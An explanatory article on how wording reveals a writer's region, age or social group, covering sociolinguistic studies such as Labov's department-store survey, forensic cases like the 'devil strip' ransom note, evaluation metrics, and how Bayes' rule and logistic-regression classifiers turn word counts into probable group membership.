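# What wording reveals about a writer's social group, and how well language models can infer it

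## What a text can reveal about its writer

People from the same place, generation or trade tend to share habits of language, so a piece of writing carries some evidence about its writer. Attribute inference means guessing a property of a writer, such as age, gender or home region, from their text. Sociolinguists, who study how language varies across a society, discovered much of what makes this possible. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style (usually by counting words and other small features), turned it into a statistical method. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it from ordinary prose.

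Suppose someone types this to a chatbot:

> I teach third grade and my car needs washed before Friday, there's road salt all over it. Will dish soap hurt the paint?

The writer explicitly states one fact about themselves, that they are a teacher. This is called self-disclosure, and recognizing it takes no inference. The topic reveals a little more. Someone who asks about salt on a car probably owns a car and probably lives where crews salt icy roads in winter. The same question in different words would suggest the same things.

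The wording is a separate source of evidence. Most English speakers would write "needs washing" or "needs to be washed". Duncan (2025), in *Placing the ‘‘Needs Washed’’ Construction in a Broader Settler Colonial Context*, describes "needs washed" as a minority feature of British and American varieties of English, which Scots-Irish migrants are thought to have carried to America in the colonial period. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why “bad” English isn’t* places its American centre in Pennsylvania, says it extends into nearby states to the west and southwest, and also notes it in Scotland. "Third grade" and "dish soap" make America more likely than Scotland, where a teacher would more likely write "Primary 4" and "washing-up liquid". "Dish soap" and the salt would also fit Canada, but a Canadian teacher would more likely write "Grade 3", and Duncan notes that "needs washed" is largely absent there.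 Pennsylvania or a nearby state is therefore a fair guess, even though the writer has named no place. The strength of that guess depends on how common each phrase is inside and outside the region.

Researchers usually separate what writers say about themselves directly from everything else that could reveal who they are. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected ChatGPT histories from volunteers and had a language model find and remove messages with statements such as "As a single mother..." before testing what a reader could still infer. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) uses two automated judges. One looks for direct statements about any of 24 attributes. The other checks whether a message, read with the dialogue before it, would let a careful reader narrow an attribute down, and it counts local references and workplace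 jargon as well as wording typical of a region or a first language. Neither design separates topic from wording, so a good score shows that something leaked, but not whether the writer could have prevented the leak by phrasing things differently.

Separating wording from content is harder than it looks. *Textual Stylistic Variation* (2022) treats style as the difference between two ways of saying the same thing, so a choice belongs to wording if the writer could have swapped the phrase and kept the meaning. "Needs washed" passes this test because the writer could have put "needs to be washed", but "road salt" fails. A computer that counts words cannot apply the test directly, so researchers sort the words in advance. Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2013), in *Authorship Attribution*, labelled 512 function words (common grammatical words such as "the" or "of", which reveal little about the topic)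 as style, 1,000 of the most distinctive vocabulary words as content, and three-character sequences as a mixture. When they tried to work out which of twenty bloggers had written a post, what the bloggers wrote about was at least as useful as their grammar. With the same learning method, content words gave the right name 72.5% of the time and function words alone 63.2%.

Even the use of function words depends partly on topic. Koppel and colleagues found "he" more often in Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter* and "she" more often in his *The House of the Seven Gables*. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey of the field, cites a study of two Greek newspaper writers in which the use of four of ten frequent function words changed significantly with the subject.

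### Dialect, register and idiolect

A dialect is a variety of a language shared by the people of a region or social group, while a register is a variety suited to a situation, such as writing an exam answer or messaging a friend. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) attribute dialects to people's backgrounds and registers to the circumstances in which they communicate. Linguists use "dialect" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, so British and American English both count, as do the smaller regional dialects within each. One regional dialect can blend into the next, and any real text belongs to both a dialect and a register.

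Lancaster University's *Language Variation*, a page from a course on style, calls dialect semi-permanent, whereas register can change from minute to minute. It names three things that move register: the medium (speech or writing), the domain (the subject matter and the purpose) and the tenor (who the other person is, and how formal the occasion). The teacher with the salty car might write to a friend down the corridor:

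> ugh my whiteboard needs cleaned AGAIN

and, ten minutes later, to the school's building manager:

> The whiteboard in Room 12 needs cleaned before Monday's open house.

In the message to the manager, the teacher drops the capitals and the "ugh" and writes a full sentence with a room number. The teacher's age and home region are the same in both messages. "Needs cleaned" appears in both because it is part of the teacher's dialect. But a teacher who had learned that some readers take it for a mistake could have written "needs to be cleaned" to the manager, which would have removed the clue to the region even though the teacher still came from there.

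A reader who took the first message for a teenager's and the second for a middle-aged person's would be mistaking the effect of the occasion for a trait of the writer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports this error in several of the six language models it tested. Messages to chatbots are especially easy to misread in this way because people write to chatbots in a distinct register. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and formality and 5.3% higher on grammatical fluency than messages to chatbots. A system that learned how educated people write from their letters to other people could easily underestimate their education when they write to a chatbot.

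An idiolect is one person's own habits of language. Grieve and colleagues treat it as the narrowest possible dialect, with a single speaker. Wang describes a dispute over whether idiolects are distinct enough to identify people. The forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard held that every native speaker has an individual version of the language, but conceded that nobody had begun to work out how much data it would take to characterise one. The sociolinguist William Labov argued that learners converge on the pattern of their community until the remaining individual variation no longer matters linguistically. Andrea Nini defines an idiolect as a series of grammars that changes over a lifetime, so any comparison with a fingerprint holds only for a limited period.

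In 2023 work that Wang also discusses, Jack Grieve accepts that stylometry can tell authors apart but disputes why it works. Grieve compared two newspaper columnists of similar background who wrote for the same paper. Counts of the words they used distinguished them well, which Grieve attributes mainly to each having settled on a slightly different register for the job. If the differences came from personal habits instead, they should also appear in the columnists' text messages, but if they came from register, they may not. Wang doesn't choose between these explanations and recommends studying the same writers across situations to find out.

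### Placing, naming and matching writers

Attribute inference places a writer in a group. Much of the literature calls it author profiling, and *Computational methods in authorship attribution* (2009) describes it as the case with no candidate authors, where the analyst tries to provide as much demographic or psychological information about the writer as possible. For the car message, the question might be whether the writer comes from Pennsylvania. Answering it requires texts by many people whose home region is known, but no other texts by this writer.

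Authorship attribution works out which individual wrote a text. The analyst needs a list of candidates and samples of their writing, such as emails from each third-grade teacher in a school district. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) distinguishes a closed set, in which the true author is always on the list, from an open set, in which the true author may be missing and the method has to detect that. Real cases are often open. The length of the list also matters a great deal when judging accuracy. Koppel and colleagues tried a simple matching method with 10,000 bloggers as candidates, and it picked the right one for 46% of 500-word snippets. Random guessing would be right 0.01% of the time, compared with 50% if there were only two candidates.

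Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether two texts have the same writer, without needing to know who that is. For example, it could test whether the person who asked about the car also wrote an anonymous complaint about the school. Koppel and colleagues call this the fundamental problem of the field, because a method that solved it could also solve attribution by checking a text against each candidate. Their method was right for 87.3% of 1,000 pairs of 500-word blog posts, where half of the pairs shared an author.

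Published research leans towards identifying the writer. *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 93 studies of attribution and verification, 59 on attribution alone and 22 on verification alone. It lists profiling as a separate sub-field. In practice, the tasks help one another. A guess that the writer teaches young children in Pennsylvania doesn't identify them, but it shortens the list of people worth comparing.

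Attribute inference has the widest reach among people who write to language models, because it works even on those who have never published anything. A chatbot can answer the question about dish soap without mentioning any guess about where the writer lives, so the writer is unlikely to notice one. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 people in the United States read short texts and judged which of eight attributes a model could infer. They did only a little better than chance. A forensic linguist has to examine each text individually, while a company that holds a million chat histories can cheaply have a model analyze them all. That company need not be the one that runs the chatbot. Zaman and Garimella list researchers, public datasets, court-ordered retention and advertising among the places where chat logs now end up, usually with the names removed.

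### How to tell whether the guesses are any good

The most obvious measure is accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right. It can mislead badly when one group is much larger than the other. Take 1,000 writers, of whom 100 come from Pennsylvania, and a classifier (a program that assigns a label to each text) with these invented results:

| | Guessed Pennsylvania | Guessed elsewhere | Total |
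|---|---|---|---|
| From Pennsylvania | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| From elsewhere | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right 60 + 840 = 900 times, so its accuracy is 90%. A program that ignored the text and answered "elsewhere" every time would also score 90%. This score from always guessing the most common label is called the majority-class baseline, and readers can learn very little from an accuracy figure reported without it.

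Precision and recall show what the classifier has achieved. Precision is the share of guesses of a label that are right. Of the 120 writers labelled Pennsylvanian, 60 really are, so precision is 50%. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. It finds 60 of the 100 Pennsylvanians, so recall is 60%. The lazy program has a recall of zero. Precision falls as the group gets rarer, even if the classifier stays the same.

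The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.55

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system cannot get a high F1 by labelling everyone Pennsylvanian (perfect recall, 10% precision) or by labelling only the one writer it is surest of. Many studies report a weighted F1, which averages the scores for all the labels in proportion to the size of each group. In the invented example, the F1 is 0.94 for "elsewhere" but a mediocre 0.55 for Pennsylvanians, which barely lowers the weighted F1 of 0.90. The lazy program gets a weighted F1 of 0.85. In a real case, the model that Zaman and Garimella tested scored a weighted F1 of 0.51 on age bracket while correctly identifying nobody aged 45 or over.

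A system can usually raise its precision by declining to answer when it is unsure, though this lowers its recall. Koppel and colleagues ran their matching method 100 times on each snippet, each time with a different random 40% of the features, and named an author only if the same one ranked first in more than 90% of the runs. Otherwise the program returned "Don't Know". With 1,000 candidates, this gave 93.2% precision at 39.3% recall. That trade-off might suit an investigator who will act on a single name, but it would make less sense for an advertiser, who loses little from a wrong guess.

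These figures all depend on knowing the true answers, which are hard to get for private conversations. Zaman and Garimella paid 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for their histories and asked them their age, gender and country. Wang and colleagues used synthetic online comments, which come with known answers, because existing collections of chatbot conversations don't record who the users were. Results on synthetic comments may not carry over to what people type to a chatbot.

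Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the classifier in the table gave 90% confidence to each of its 120 guesses of Pennsylvania, it would be badly overconfident, since half of them are wrong. A confidence of 50% would be well calibrated. But good calibration doesn't make a system informative. A program that ignored the text and gave every writer a 10% chance of coming from Pennsylvania would be perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 people.

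## How sociolinguists place speakers by region and social group

Sociolinguists study how people choose between ways of saying the same thing. They call such a choice a linguistic variable if the rates of the options differ between groups or situations, and they call each option a variant. For example, "needs washed" and "needs to be washed" are two variants of one variable. "Anyone" and "anybody" are variants of another, and New Yorkers' pronunciations of "car" with and without the r are variants of a third.

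After choosing a variable, the researcher finds every place in the recordings or texts where either variant could have occurred and notes which one did. This lets them compare rates between groups, or for the same people in different situations. For the New York r, "car" and "card" count but "red" doesn't, because all New Yorkers pronounce the r there. Raw counts can mislead because they mostly reflect how much someone wrote. If one teacher uses phrases like "needs washed" in four of 40 possible places in her emails and a colleague uses them in three of four, their rates are 10% and 75%, and the colleague is more likely to be from Pennsylvania despite the lower count.

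### Labov's department stores

In November 1962 William Labov asked staff in three Manhattan department stores for directions. He suspected that New Yorkers of higher social standing pronounced more r's after vowels (Labov, 1972, *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores*). People speak more formally in interviews, which could distort the evidence, but staff answering a customer wouldn't know that anyone was studying their speech.

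The stores were Saks Fifth Avenue, Macy's and S. Klein, in descending order of prestige. In newspaper ads over four days, a woman's coat cost $90 at Saks, $79.95 at Macy's and $23 at S. Klein. Labov asked employees where to find a department that was on the fourth floor, and they normally answered "Fourth floor." He then leaned forward and said "Excuse me?", which usually produced a second, more careful "Fourth floor." Once out of sight, he wrote down which r's the employee had pronounced, out of a possible four. The 264 exchanges took about six and a half hours.

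This was a demanding test because the staff did much the same work in all three stores. Pay didn't follow the stores' ranking either, since former employees generally agreed that Saks paid less than Macy's. Even so, 62% of the staff at Saks pronounced at least one r, against 51% at Macy's and 20% at Klein's. Labov's counts also give the percentage of r's that employees pronounced in each word, leaving out doubtful cases:

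| | "Fourth", first answer | "Floor", first answer | "Fourth", repeated | "Floor", repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saks (68 people) | 30% | 63% | 40% | 64% |
| Macy's (125 people) | 29% | 44% | 21% | 61% |
| S. Klein (71 people) | 5% | 8% | 13% | 18% |

The stores rank in the same order in every column. Klein's had more Black employees than the other two, and the mix of jobs differed between stores, so Labov also compared only white saleswomen from New York and found the same order, with somewhat smaller gaps. A similar difference appeared within Saks, where 46% of staff on the crowded ground floor pronounced at least one r, compared with 74% on the more spacious upper floors.

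Labov's method was clearly open to bias, because the listener knew the expected result and had no recording to check. The age differences offer some reassurance. Younger staff used more r at Saks, older staff used more at Macy's, and age made no clear difference at Klein's. Labov's tape-recorded interviews with a random sample of Lower East Side residents showed the same unexpected pattern across three social classes. This makes it less likely that the listener's expectations produced the pattern, although several of the interview groups contained fewer than ten people.

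Labov used the repeated answers to see how pronunciation changes when people take more care. Across the three stores, pronunciation of the r in "floor" rose from 39% to 48%, but in "fourth" it rose only from 23% to 24%. Labov accepted that asking people to repeat themselves has only a limited effect on how formally they speak. The Lower East Side interviews covered a wider range of formality because people also read passages and word lists aloud. In the most formal tasks, lower-middle-class speakers increased their use of r so much that they pronounced it more often than the class above them. Linguists call this change in pronunciation with formality style-shifting, and it can cause a sample of someone's most careful speech to place them in the wrong class.

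People also change how they speak depending on who is listening. *A Department Store Study for the 21st Century* followed five consultants at a Manhattan bridal salon on the television show *Say Yes to the Dress*. Their pronunciation of r differed significantly with the bride's budget, which ranged from $1,000 to no limit, so it was evidence about the customer as well as the consultant.

Labov's percentages describe groups and support only a weak guess about an individual. At Klein's, 80% of the staff pronounced no r at all, compared with 38% at Saks, so dropping every r was only about twice as common at Klein's. The clue was also going out of date. Labov notes that New York schools taught before the Second World War that dropping the r was correct, and that many older upper-middle-class speakers still followed that rule in 1962. Guy's *Saks vs. Macys* describes repeats of the study in 1986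 and 2009 that let linguists track the continuing spread of the pronounced r.

### Drawing dialect maps

Studying regional differences requires a different method, because researchers need comparable answers from hundreds of places. Traditionally, they use a very long questionnaire. Wolfram and Schilling (2015), in *Regional Varieties of English*, report that the *Dictionary of American Regional English* (DARE) used more than 1,800 questions. Fieldworkers try not to suggest an answer, so they ask what a person calls the heavy pan for frying rather than whether the person says "skillet". Another question asked for the name of the strip of grass and trees between the sidewalk and the curb. One tally in the *DARE Data Summary* has eleven answers and seven different names: "boulevard" four times, "terrace" twice, and "curb strip", "curbline", "devil's strip", "lawn" and "parkway" once each.

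The researcher then plots the answers on a map. In the 1930s and 1940s, people in northern Pennsylvania said "pail" and people in the south of the state said "bucket", so a dialectologist could draw a line, called an isogloss, between the two areas. But "pail" also turned up in pockets of Virginia, North Carolina and Georgia, and Wolfram and Schilling consider sharp boundaries less typical than transition zones, where neighbors use different words or one person uses both.

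Dialectologists look for places where many isoglosses run close together, because treating every isogloss as a dialect boundary would produce as many dialects as words. Hans Kurath used such bundles in 1949 to divide the eastern United States into the North, the Midland and the South. In a 1987 survey based on 800 regional words, Carver counted how many of a region's typical words people used in each place. People in the core of the Northeast used 20 to 24 of its typical words, and people in the next layer out used 15 to 19. On this view, the evidence for a dialect area is strongest at its center and weakens toward its edges.

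The choice of informants also affects the map. The Linguistic Atlas of the United States and Canada, which began in 1931, looked for older rural men who had seldom moved and who preserved old words. The *Atlas of North American English* of 2006 preferred young women, who tend to lead changes in language, and analyzed the vowels of 439 speakers. The older survey's informants don't represent the many writers who moved while growing up.

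The dialect map that most Americans have seen comes from the Harvard Dialect Survey. Its creator, the linguist Bert Vaux, told Texas Public Radio (2014) that students arrived at Harvard in the early 1990s with regional accents and words but became hard to place within several weeks. The survey began as a photocopied handout in Vaux's dialect course, and he and a student, Scott Golder, turned it into a web survey (Harvard Gazette, 2002). The blog Simanaitis Says (2013) counts 122 questions and 30,788 respondents, though other accounts give different numbers of respondents. In 2013 Josh Katz, then a graduate student in statistics, made colored maps from the answers, and that December *The New York Times* published his quiz, which guesses where readers come from by the words they choose.

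The answers are self-reports, which is a problem when a question asks how someone pronounces "caramel". Language Log's *About those dialect maps making the rounds…* calls the format less than ideal for that reason, but credits it with gathering a lot of data quickly and without many fieldworkers. A more basic limitation for placing the writer of an ordinary text is that the quiz asks about things whose names vary by region, such as soft drinks and strips of grass, which the writer may rarely mention.

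### What survives in writing

Most of Labov's evidence is lost in writing, because employees of Saks and Klein's would spell "fourth floor" the same way. Writers can show a few pronunciations by deliberately changing the spelling. For example, Eckert (2012), in *Three Waves of Variation Study*, mentions "Stillers", the local pronunciation of the Steelers, Pittsburgh's football team. Standard spellings such as "colour" and "color", as well as vocabulary and grammar, can reveal a writer's country without the writer thinking about it.

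African American English, a variety that many but not all Black Americans speak, has several grammatical features that survive in writing. "She be working late" means that she usually works late, while "she working late" can mean that she is doing so now. A reader who doesn't know the rule may take both for mistakes and think less of the writer. The variety also allows two negatives where standard English has one, as in "she didn't say nothing". Many other dialects do too, so the double negative is much weaker evidence of a writer's social group than the habitual "be". The absence of these features is also weak evidence. Eckert cites a 1969 study of African American speakers in Detroit in which women's speech was consistently more standard than men's across the social classes.

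Multicultural London English developed among young people in ethnically mixed parts of London. Its speakers can use "man" as a pronoun ("man's tired" may mean "I'm tired") and "bare" to mean "a lot of". Young Londoners of many backgrounds share these features, and some of the vocabulary has spread well beyond the city. A text message that says "bare people there" therefore suggests a fairly young British writer but is poor evidence of the writer's ethnicity.

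Examples like these are easiest to find in casual writing. Eisenstein (2015), in *Sociolinguistic Variation in Online Social Media*, reports that the language of social media varies with geography and ethnicity, even though people sometimes describe it as a single dialect. Such examples seem much harder to find in edited newspapers, because almost everyone who writes to one is trying to write standard English, and an editor may remove any nonstandard wording they miss.

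Jack Grieve nevertheless looked for dialects there in his 2016 book *Regional Variation in Written American English*, using letters to the editor from cities across the United States. The book tracks 135 alternations, with 295 variants in total, including "anyone" or "anybody", "do not" or "don't", "rarely" or "seldom", and "though", "although" or "even though". Writing on nearly any topic involves some of these choices, so they avoid the quiz's difficulty.

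Grieve measured how often each city's letters used each variant and plotted the rates. Because such maps are noisy, Grieve then used a statistic that compares each city with its neighbors to find areas where rates are generally high or low. Factor analysis, which identifies variables that rise and fall together, reduced the maps to three common patterns. Finally, Grieve grouped the cities by these patterns, using a method that lets a city belong partly to more than one group. The result was five regions: the Northeast, the Midwest, the Southeast, the South Central states and the West.

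So regional variation appears even in careful standard prose. But Grieve pooled the letters from each city, and a regional difference that is clear across all of a city's letters can be far too small to place one writer who prefers "anybody". Grieve also examines whether some regions write more formally than others, but a contraction in a single letter could come from an informal region or an informal person. Grieve later argued that register explains much of what looks like personal style in newspaper columnists, which raises a similar doubt about what one writer's wording reveals.

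Dunn (2025), in *Syntactic Variation from Individuals to Populations*, raises another objection, arguing that lists of alternations like Grieve's rest on linguists' intuitions about prestigious varieties of English, and that many of the items are closer to vocabulary than to grammar. A linguist relying on intuition can't list the constructions of Nigerian English. Dunn instead uses a computer to learn grammatical patterns from a large collection of texts, then tests how well those patterns predict a writer's dialect, with data on more than 300 local dialects in fourteen countries. This approach is broader, but a reader can't check a learned pattern as easily as a map of "anybody".

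Automated methods that use vocabulary can also succeed for the wrong reason. Roemling (2024), in *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*, examined which words mattered most to programs that assign German-language social media posts to regional varieties. Many were real dialect words, but the programs also relied on place names, which people from other regions can use too.

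### The "devil strip" ransom note

The best-known story of a single word placing a writer comes from police work. Roger Shuy, an American linguist who advised investigators, tells it in his essay *Crime Solvers' Tool Kit*. In his account, someone abducted a girl and left her parents a penciled note telling them to put $10,000 in a diaper bag and leave it in a green "trash kan" on "the devil strip at corner 18th and Carlson".

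Shuy first noticed that the writer misspelled words as "kan", "kops" and "dautter", but spelled "precious", "diaper" and "watching" correctly and punctuated well. He concluded that an educated person was pretending to be less educated. The phrase "devil strip", for the grass between sidewalk and curb, pointed to the area around Akron, Ohio. The police had only one well-educated man from Akron on their list of suspects, and Shuy reports that they used the clues to obtain a confession.

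The inference is a good one, partly because people seldom know that "devil strip" is regional. In Bob on Books' *Growing Up in Working Class Youngstown Devil Strips* (2023), the writer recalls thinking that everyone used the term until a listener looked puzzled. A kidnapper who deliberately misspelled "cops" could easily have overlooked that "devil strip" was regional. Shuy was well placed to notice the term, having been born in Akron, according to Wikipedia's *Roger Shuy*.

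Popular versions of the story, though, overstate how narrowly the phrase places a speaker. Jack Hitt wrote in The New Yorker that it is used only in Akron, but Bob on Books describes growing up with it in Youngstown, about fifty miles away. A reader's comment on A Way with Words' *hell strip* gives DARE's label as "chiefly northeast Ohio". The same radio program's *Devil Strip* adds that people once used it in Buffalo, Rochester, Toronto, Montreal and Ottawa. This wider range would have mattered little to police who had a handful of suspects, one of them a man from Akron. Without a list of suspects, the phrase would have left them with several million people in northeast Ohio, along with everyone who had moved away.

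The case is poorly documented. Shuy gives no date, names no victim, suspect or court, and says that he changed some names and places for confidentiality, so "18th and Carlson" may be invented. Hitt sets the crime in Illinois and adds a scene, absent from Shuy's essay, in which Shuy reads the notes, asks whether one of the suspects is an educated man born in Akron, and stuns the police. Michigan Public (2025) dates the case to the 1970s, but Hitt traces Shuy's legal work to a conversation on a flight in 1979, which would put the case at the very end of that decade. The story is reasonable evidence of how a linguist would approach such a note, but weak evidence of how often the approach works, since nobody has published the failures alongside it.

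A second case in the essay gives more reason for caution. Shuy describes a note signed "Sons of Gestapo" that was found near a train bombing in Nevada. He infers from "awoke" and "kerosene" that the writer might come from the Northeast, and he reports another confession. The signature and the note's mentions of Waco and Ruby Ridge closely match notes that investigators found in 1995 at a train derailment near Palo Verde, Arizona. Twenty years later the FBI was still asking the public to help solve that crime. Shuy changed names and places, which would explain Nevada but not the confession. The language evidence is also much weaker than in the ransom note, because Americans all over the country write "awoke" and "kerosene".

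Shuy's work on the Unabomber, who sent bombs through the mail until 1995, is easier to check. Some of the bomber's odd spellings matched ones that the *Chicago Tribune* had promoted in the 1940s and 1950s, so Shuy guessed that he had grown up in the Chicago area and was about fifty. The FBI's psychological profile had suggested a young man. The bomber, Theodore Kaczynski, had grown up in and near Chicago and was 53 when agents arrested him. Shuy later acknowledged that the linguistic profile didn't lead to the arrest, which happened because Kaczynski's brother went to the authorities.

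### Speakers who choose how they sound

All these inferences assume that a person's language reflects where they come from. Eckert's review describes how sociolinguists came to doubt this, and sorts their research into three waves.

The first wave of studies began with Labov's New York survey. Researchers recorded people, sorted them by class, sex, age and ethnicity, and found regular differences between the groups' speech in cities as far apart as Panama and Tehran. They explained style by how much attention people pay to their speech, assuming that everyone has a natural way of speaking and corrects it when being careful. If this account were complete, inferring a writer's group from a text would mainly require collecting enough data and allowing for the occasion.

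In the second wave, researchers spent long periods in communities to learn which groups mattered to residents. Eckert did this in high schools in the Detroit suburbs, where students distinguished "jocks", who built their lives around school activities and were heading for college, from "burnouts", who rejected the school and were drawn to the city. Burnouts led in three sound changes that were spreading outwards from Detroit. Most burnouts came from the lower half of the local class hierarchy and most jocks from the upper half, but there were enough exceptions for Eckert to separate the two influences, and the sound changes followed a student's group rather than their parents' class. About half the students belonged to neither group, and when Eckert included them, driving around Detroit for fun predicted the urban pronunciations better than group membership did.

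Third-wave researchers think speakers use variants to construct an identity. Eckert calls speakers "stylistic agents" who keep adjusting their language throughout their lives. Emma Moore followed a group of rebellious girls at a school in Bolton, in the north of England. Over a year, some of them joined a wilder set, the "townies", and their use of forms like "I were drunk" rose from 25% to 48%. The rate hardly changed among the girls who didn't join. This difference is in wording, so it would also appear in a text message.

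In Beijing, Qing Zhang compared managers at foreign-owned and state-owned financial firms. The managers at foreign firms had adopted a pronunciation that people associate with Hong Kong and Taiwan, and avoided some local Beijing sounds, apparently to seem cosmopolitan. Someone relying only on a dialect map would have placed them in the wrong city. The managers at state firms never used the imported pronunciation.

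Eckert argues that features travel in this way because their meanings change. First, outsiders notice how a group talks and treat one feature as a sign of membership. Then the feature comes to suggest qualities that people associate with the group, and others can use it to claim those qualities. Eckert's examples include white American boys who use features of African American English to project a kind of masculinity. Such a boy could use habitual "be" in his messages just as speakers of African American English do, which would mislead a reader trying to infer his background.

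A single habit can therefore have several explanations. eCampusOntario's *Language Variation and Change* describes a hypothetical Canadian, Maisie, who usually says "walking" rather than "walkin'". On a first-wave reading, she does so because she is a young, white, middle-class woman. On a second-wave reading, she does so because she is a jock and shares that group's respect for authority. On a third-wave reading, she is presenting herself as articulate and educated. A researcher can't tell which explanation is right by counting her "-ing" endings, and only the first would let a stranger infer much about her demographics.

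Eckert's argument also casts doubt on defining a variable as different ways of saying the same thing. If "walkin'" makes a speaker sound relaxed and "walking" makes them sound educated, the two differ in social meaning even though they describe the same action.

The older correlations still hold. Burnouts mostly came from poorer families, and Saks staff pronounced more r's. But a variant is most directly evidence of how someone was presenting themselves on one occasion. Inferring group membership from that is a further step, which is probably safest with features that people don't notice in their own language, such as "devil strip", and riskiest with famous ones, which people can easily adopt or drop.

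Eckert's summary of the third wave, on a Stanford University page, connects identity with whole styles rather than single variables, which is a reason to weigh many features together. A statistical classifier does this far more thoroughly than a detective relying on one phrase. But it has to learn from labels such as "woman" or "Pennsylvanian", and it has not been given a label for more local and changeable identities, such as that of a girl in Bolton who has recently become a townie.

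## From word counts to a probable group

Someone who notices "devil strip" in an anonymous text can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, to work out how far to shift their guess about the writer's social group. The size of the shift depends on how common the group is to begin with and how much more often its members use the phrase than other people do.

### Working out the odds

The arithmetic is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 3% means odds of 3 to 97. The base rate is the share of a group in the population before anyone reads the text. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the writer belongs to the group than if not. In these terms, Bayes' rule is:

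odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, 3% of the people who write on a home-repair forum live in northeast Ohio, and they are 20 times as likely as the forum's other writers to use the phrase "devil strip". When someone uses it, the odds that they live in northeast Ohio rise from 3/97 to 3/97 × 20 ≈ 0.62. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 0.62 / 1.62, or about 38%. The phrase is strong evidence, but the writer still probably lives somewhere else, because 97% of the forum's writers do.

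Suppose the same person also writes "needs washed", which is five times as likely in northeast Ohio as elsewhere. Multiplying again gives odds of about 3.1, or a probability of about 76%.

Multiplying by the full five is only right if the two phrases are independent. Within northeast Ohio, people who write "devil strip" must be no more likely than their neighbors to write "needs washed", and the same must hold among people elsewhere. That is doubtful. Many of the people elsewhere who write "devil strip" probably grew up in Ohio and moved away, and they would have taken "needs washed" with them. The table follows 200,000 invented writers through both versions:

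| | Northeast Ohio | Elsewhere | Chance of northeast Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All writers | 6,000 | 194,000 | 3% |
| Write "devil strip" | 1,200 | 1,940 | 38% |
| Write both, if the phrases are independent | 300 | 97 | 76% |
| Write both, if the phrases go together | 720 | 970 | 43% |

In the last row, among people who write "devil strip", 60% of northeast Ohioans also write "needs washed", as do 50% of people elsewhere. Once a reader has seen "devil strip", the likelihood ratio of "needs washed" falls from 5 to 1.2, and a reader who still multiplied by 5 would be far too confident. Similarly, a writer who uses "needs washed" in one message and "needs cleaned" in the next has shown the same habit twice, so the second use adds very little evidence.

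The base rate matters as much as the wording. If 30% of the forum's writers lived in northeast Ohio, "devil strip" alone would raise the probability that the writer lived there to 90%. If only 0.3% did, it would raise it to 6%. This is why a short list of suspects helped so much in Shuy's ransom case. The base rate must be for the people who could have written the text, and an investigator often has to guess it.

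Leaving a phrase out is much weaker evidence about a writer's group than using it. In the example, 80% of northeast Ohioans never write "devil strip", and neither do 99% of other people, so a text without it lowers the probability that the writer is from there only from 3% to 2.4%.

### How a classifier learns the weights

Researchers use a computer to estimate likelihood ratios for thousands of words from texts whose writers' groups they already know. The program first turns each text into a list of numbers, called features. *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text* (Argamon, Koppel and colleagues) divides each count by the length of the text, so that a blogger who writes more doesn't seem to use every word more often. Like the work of Koppel and colleagues, it separates style (here function words and parts of speech) from content (the 1,000 words that best distinguish the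 groups).

Short letter sequences are also useful features because they capture spellings and word endings. Argamon and colleagues mention that speakers of Romance languages often put an "o" where English has another vowel, as in "outhor" for "author". Letter sequences can link "outhor" to other misspellings of the same kind, whereas a count of whole words would record it as a separate, rare word.

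A newer option is a text embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred) that a neural network computes for a whole passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings can reflect word order and context, which simple counts miss, but they make it hard to tell which words influenced a guess.

The classifier then gives each feature a weight, positive if the feature points towards the group and negative if it points away. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, use the standard formula for this, known as logistic regression, to guess the gender of Twitter users:

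score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. The formula is closely related to the odds calculation, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The logarithms of the base-rate odds and the two likelihood ratios in the forum example are −3.48, 3.00 and 1.61. They add up to a score of 1.13, which the formula converts to a probability of 76%.

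The difference is that the computer adjusts all the weights together until the probabilities fit the known labels as well as possible, so words that usually appear together split the weight between them. This reduces the double counting in the forum example but can't always remove it, because each word has only one weight.

The constant b reflects how common the group was in the training texts. Researchers often train on equal numbers of people from each group, which gives the classifier a base rate of 50%. Suppose such a classifier puts the chance that a writer lives in northeast Ohio at 95%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. On a forum where 3% of writers live there, the correct figure would be 37%.

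A classifier with thousands of weights can easily learn accidental patterns in its training texts, a problem called overfitting. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, give the example of a word such as "John" that men in the training data happen to use three times and women never. An overfitted model would treat "John" as conclusive evidence that the writer is a man. The usual remedy, regularization, penalizes large weights so that no single word can dominate the prediction.

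Researchers check for overfitting by testing the classifier on writers whose texts weren't used to train it. Bamman and colleagues divided their Twitter users into ten parts, trained on eight, used the ninth to choose the strength of the penalty, and tested on the tenth. They did this ten times with different divisions and averaged the results. All of a person's texts have to go in the same part. If half of a blogger's posts are in the training set and half in the test set, the program could recognize her by her dog's name and get her age right without having learned anything about other people her age.

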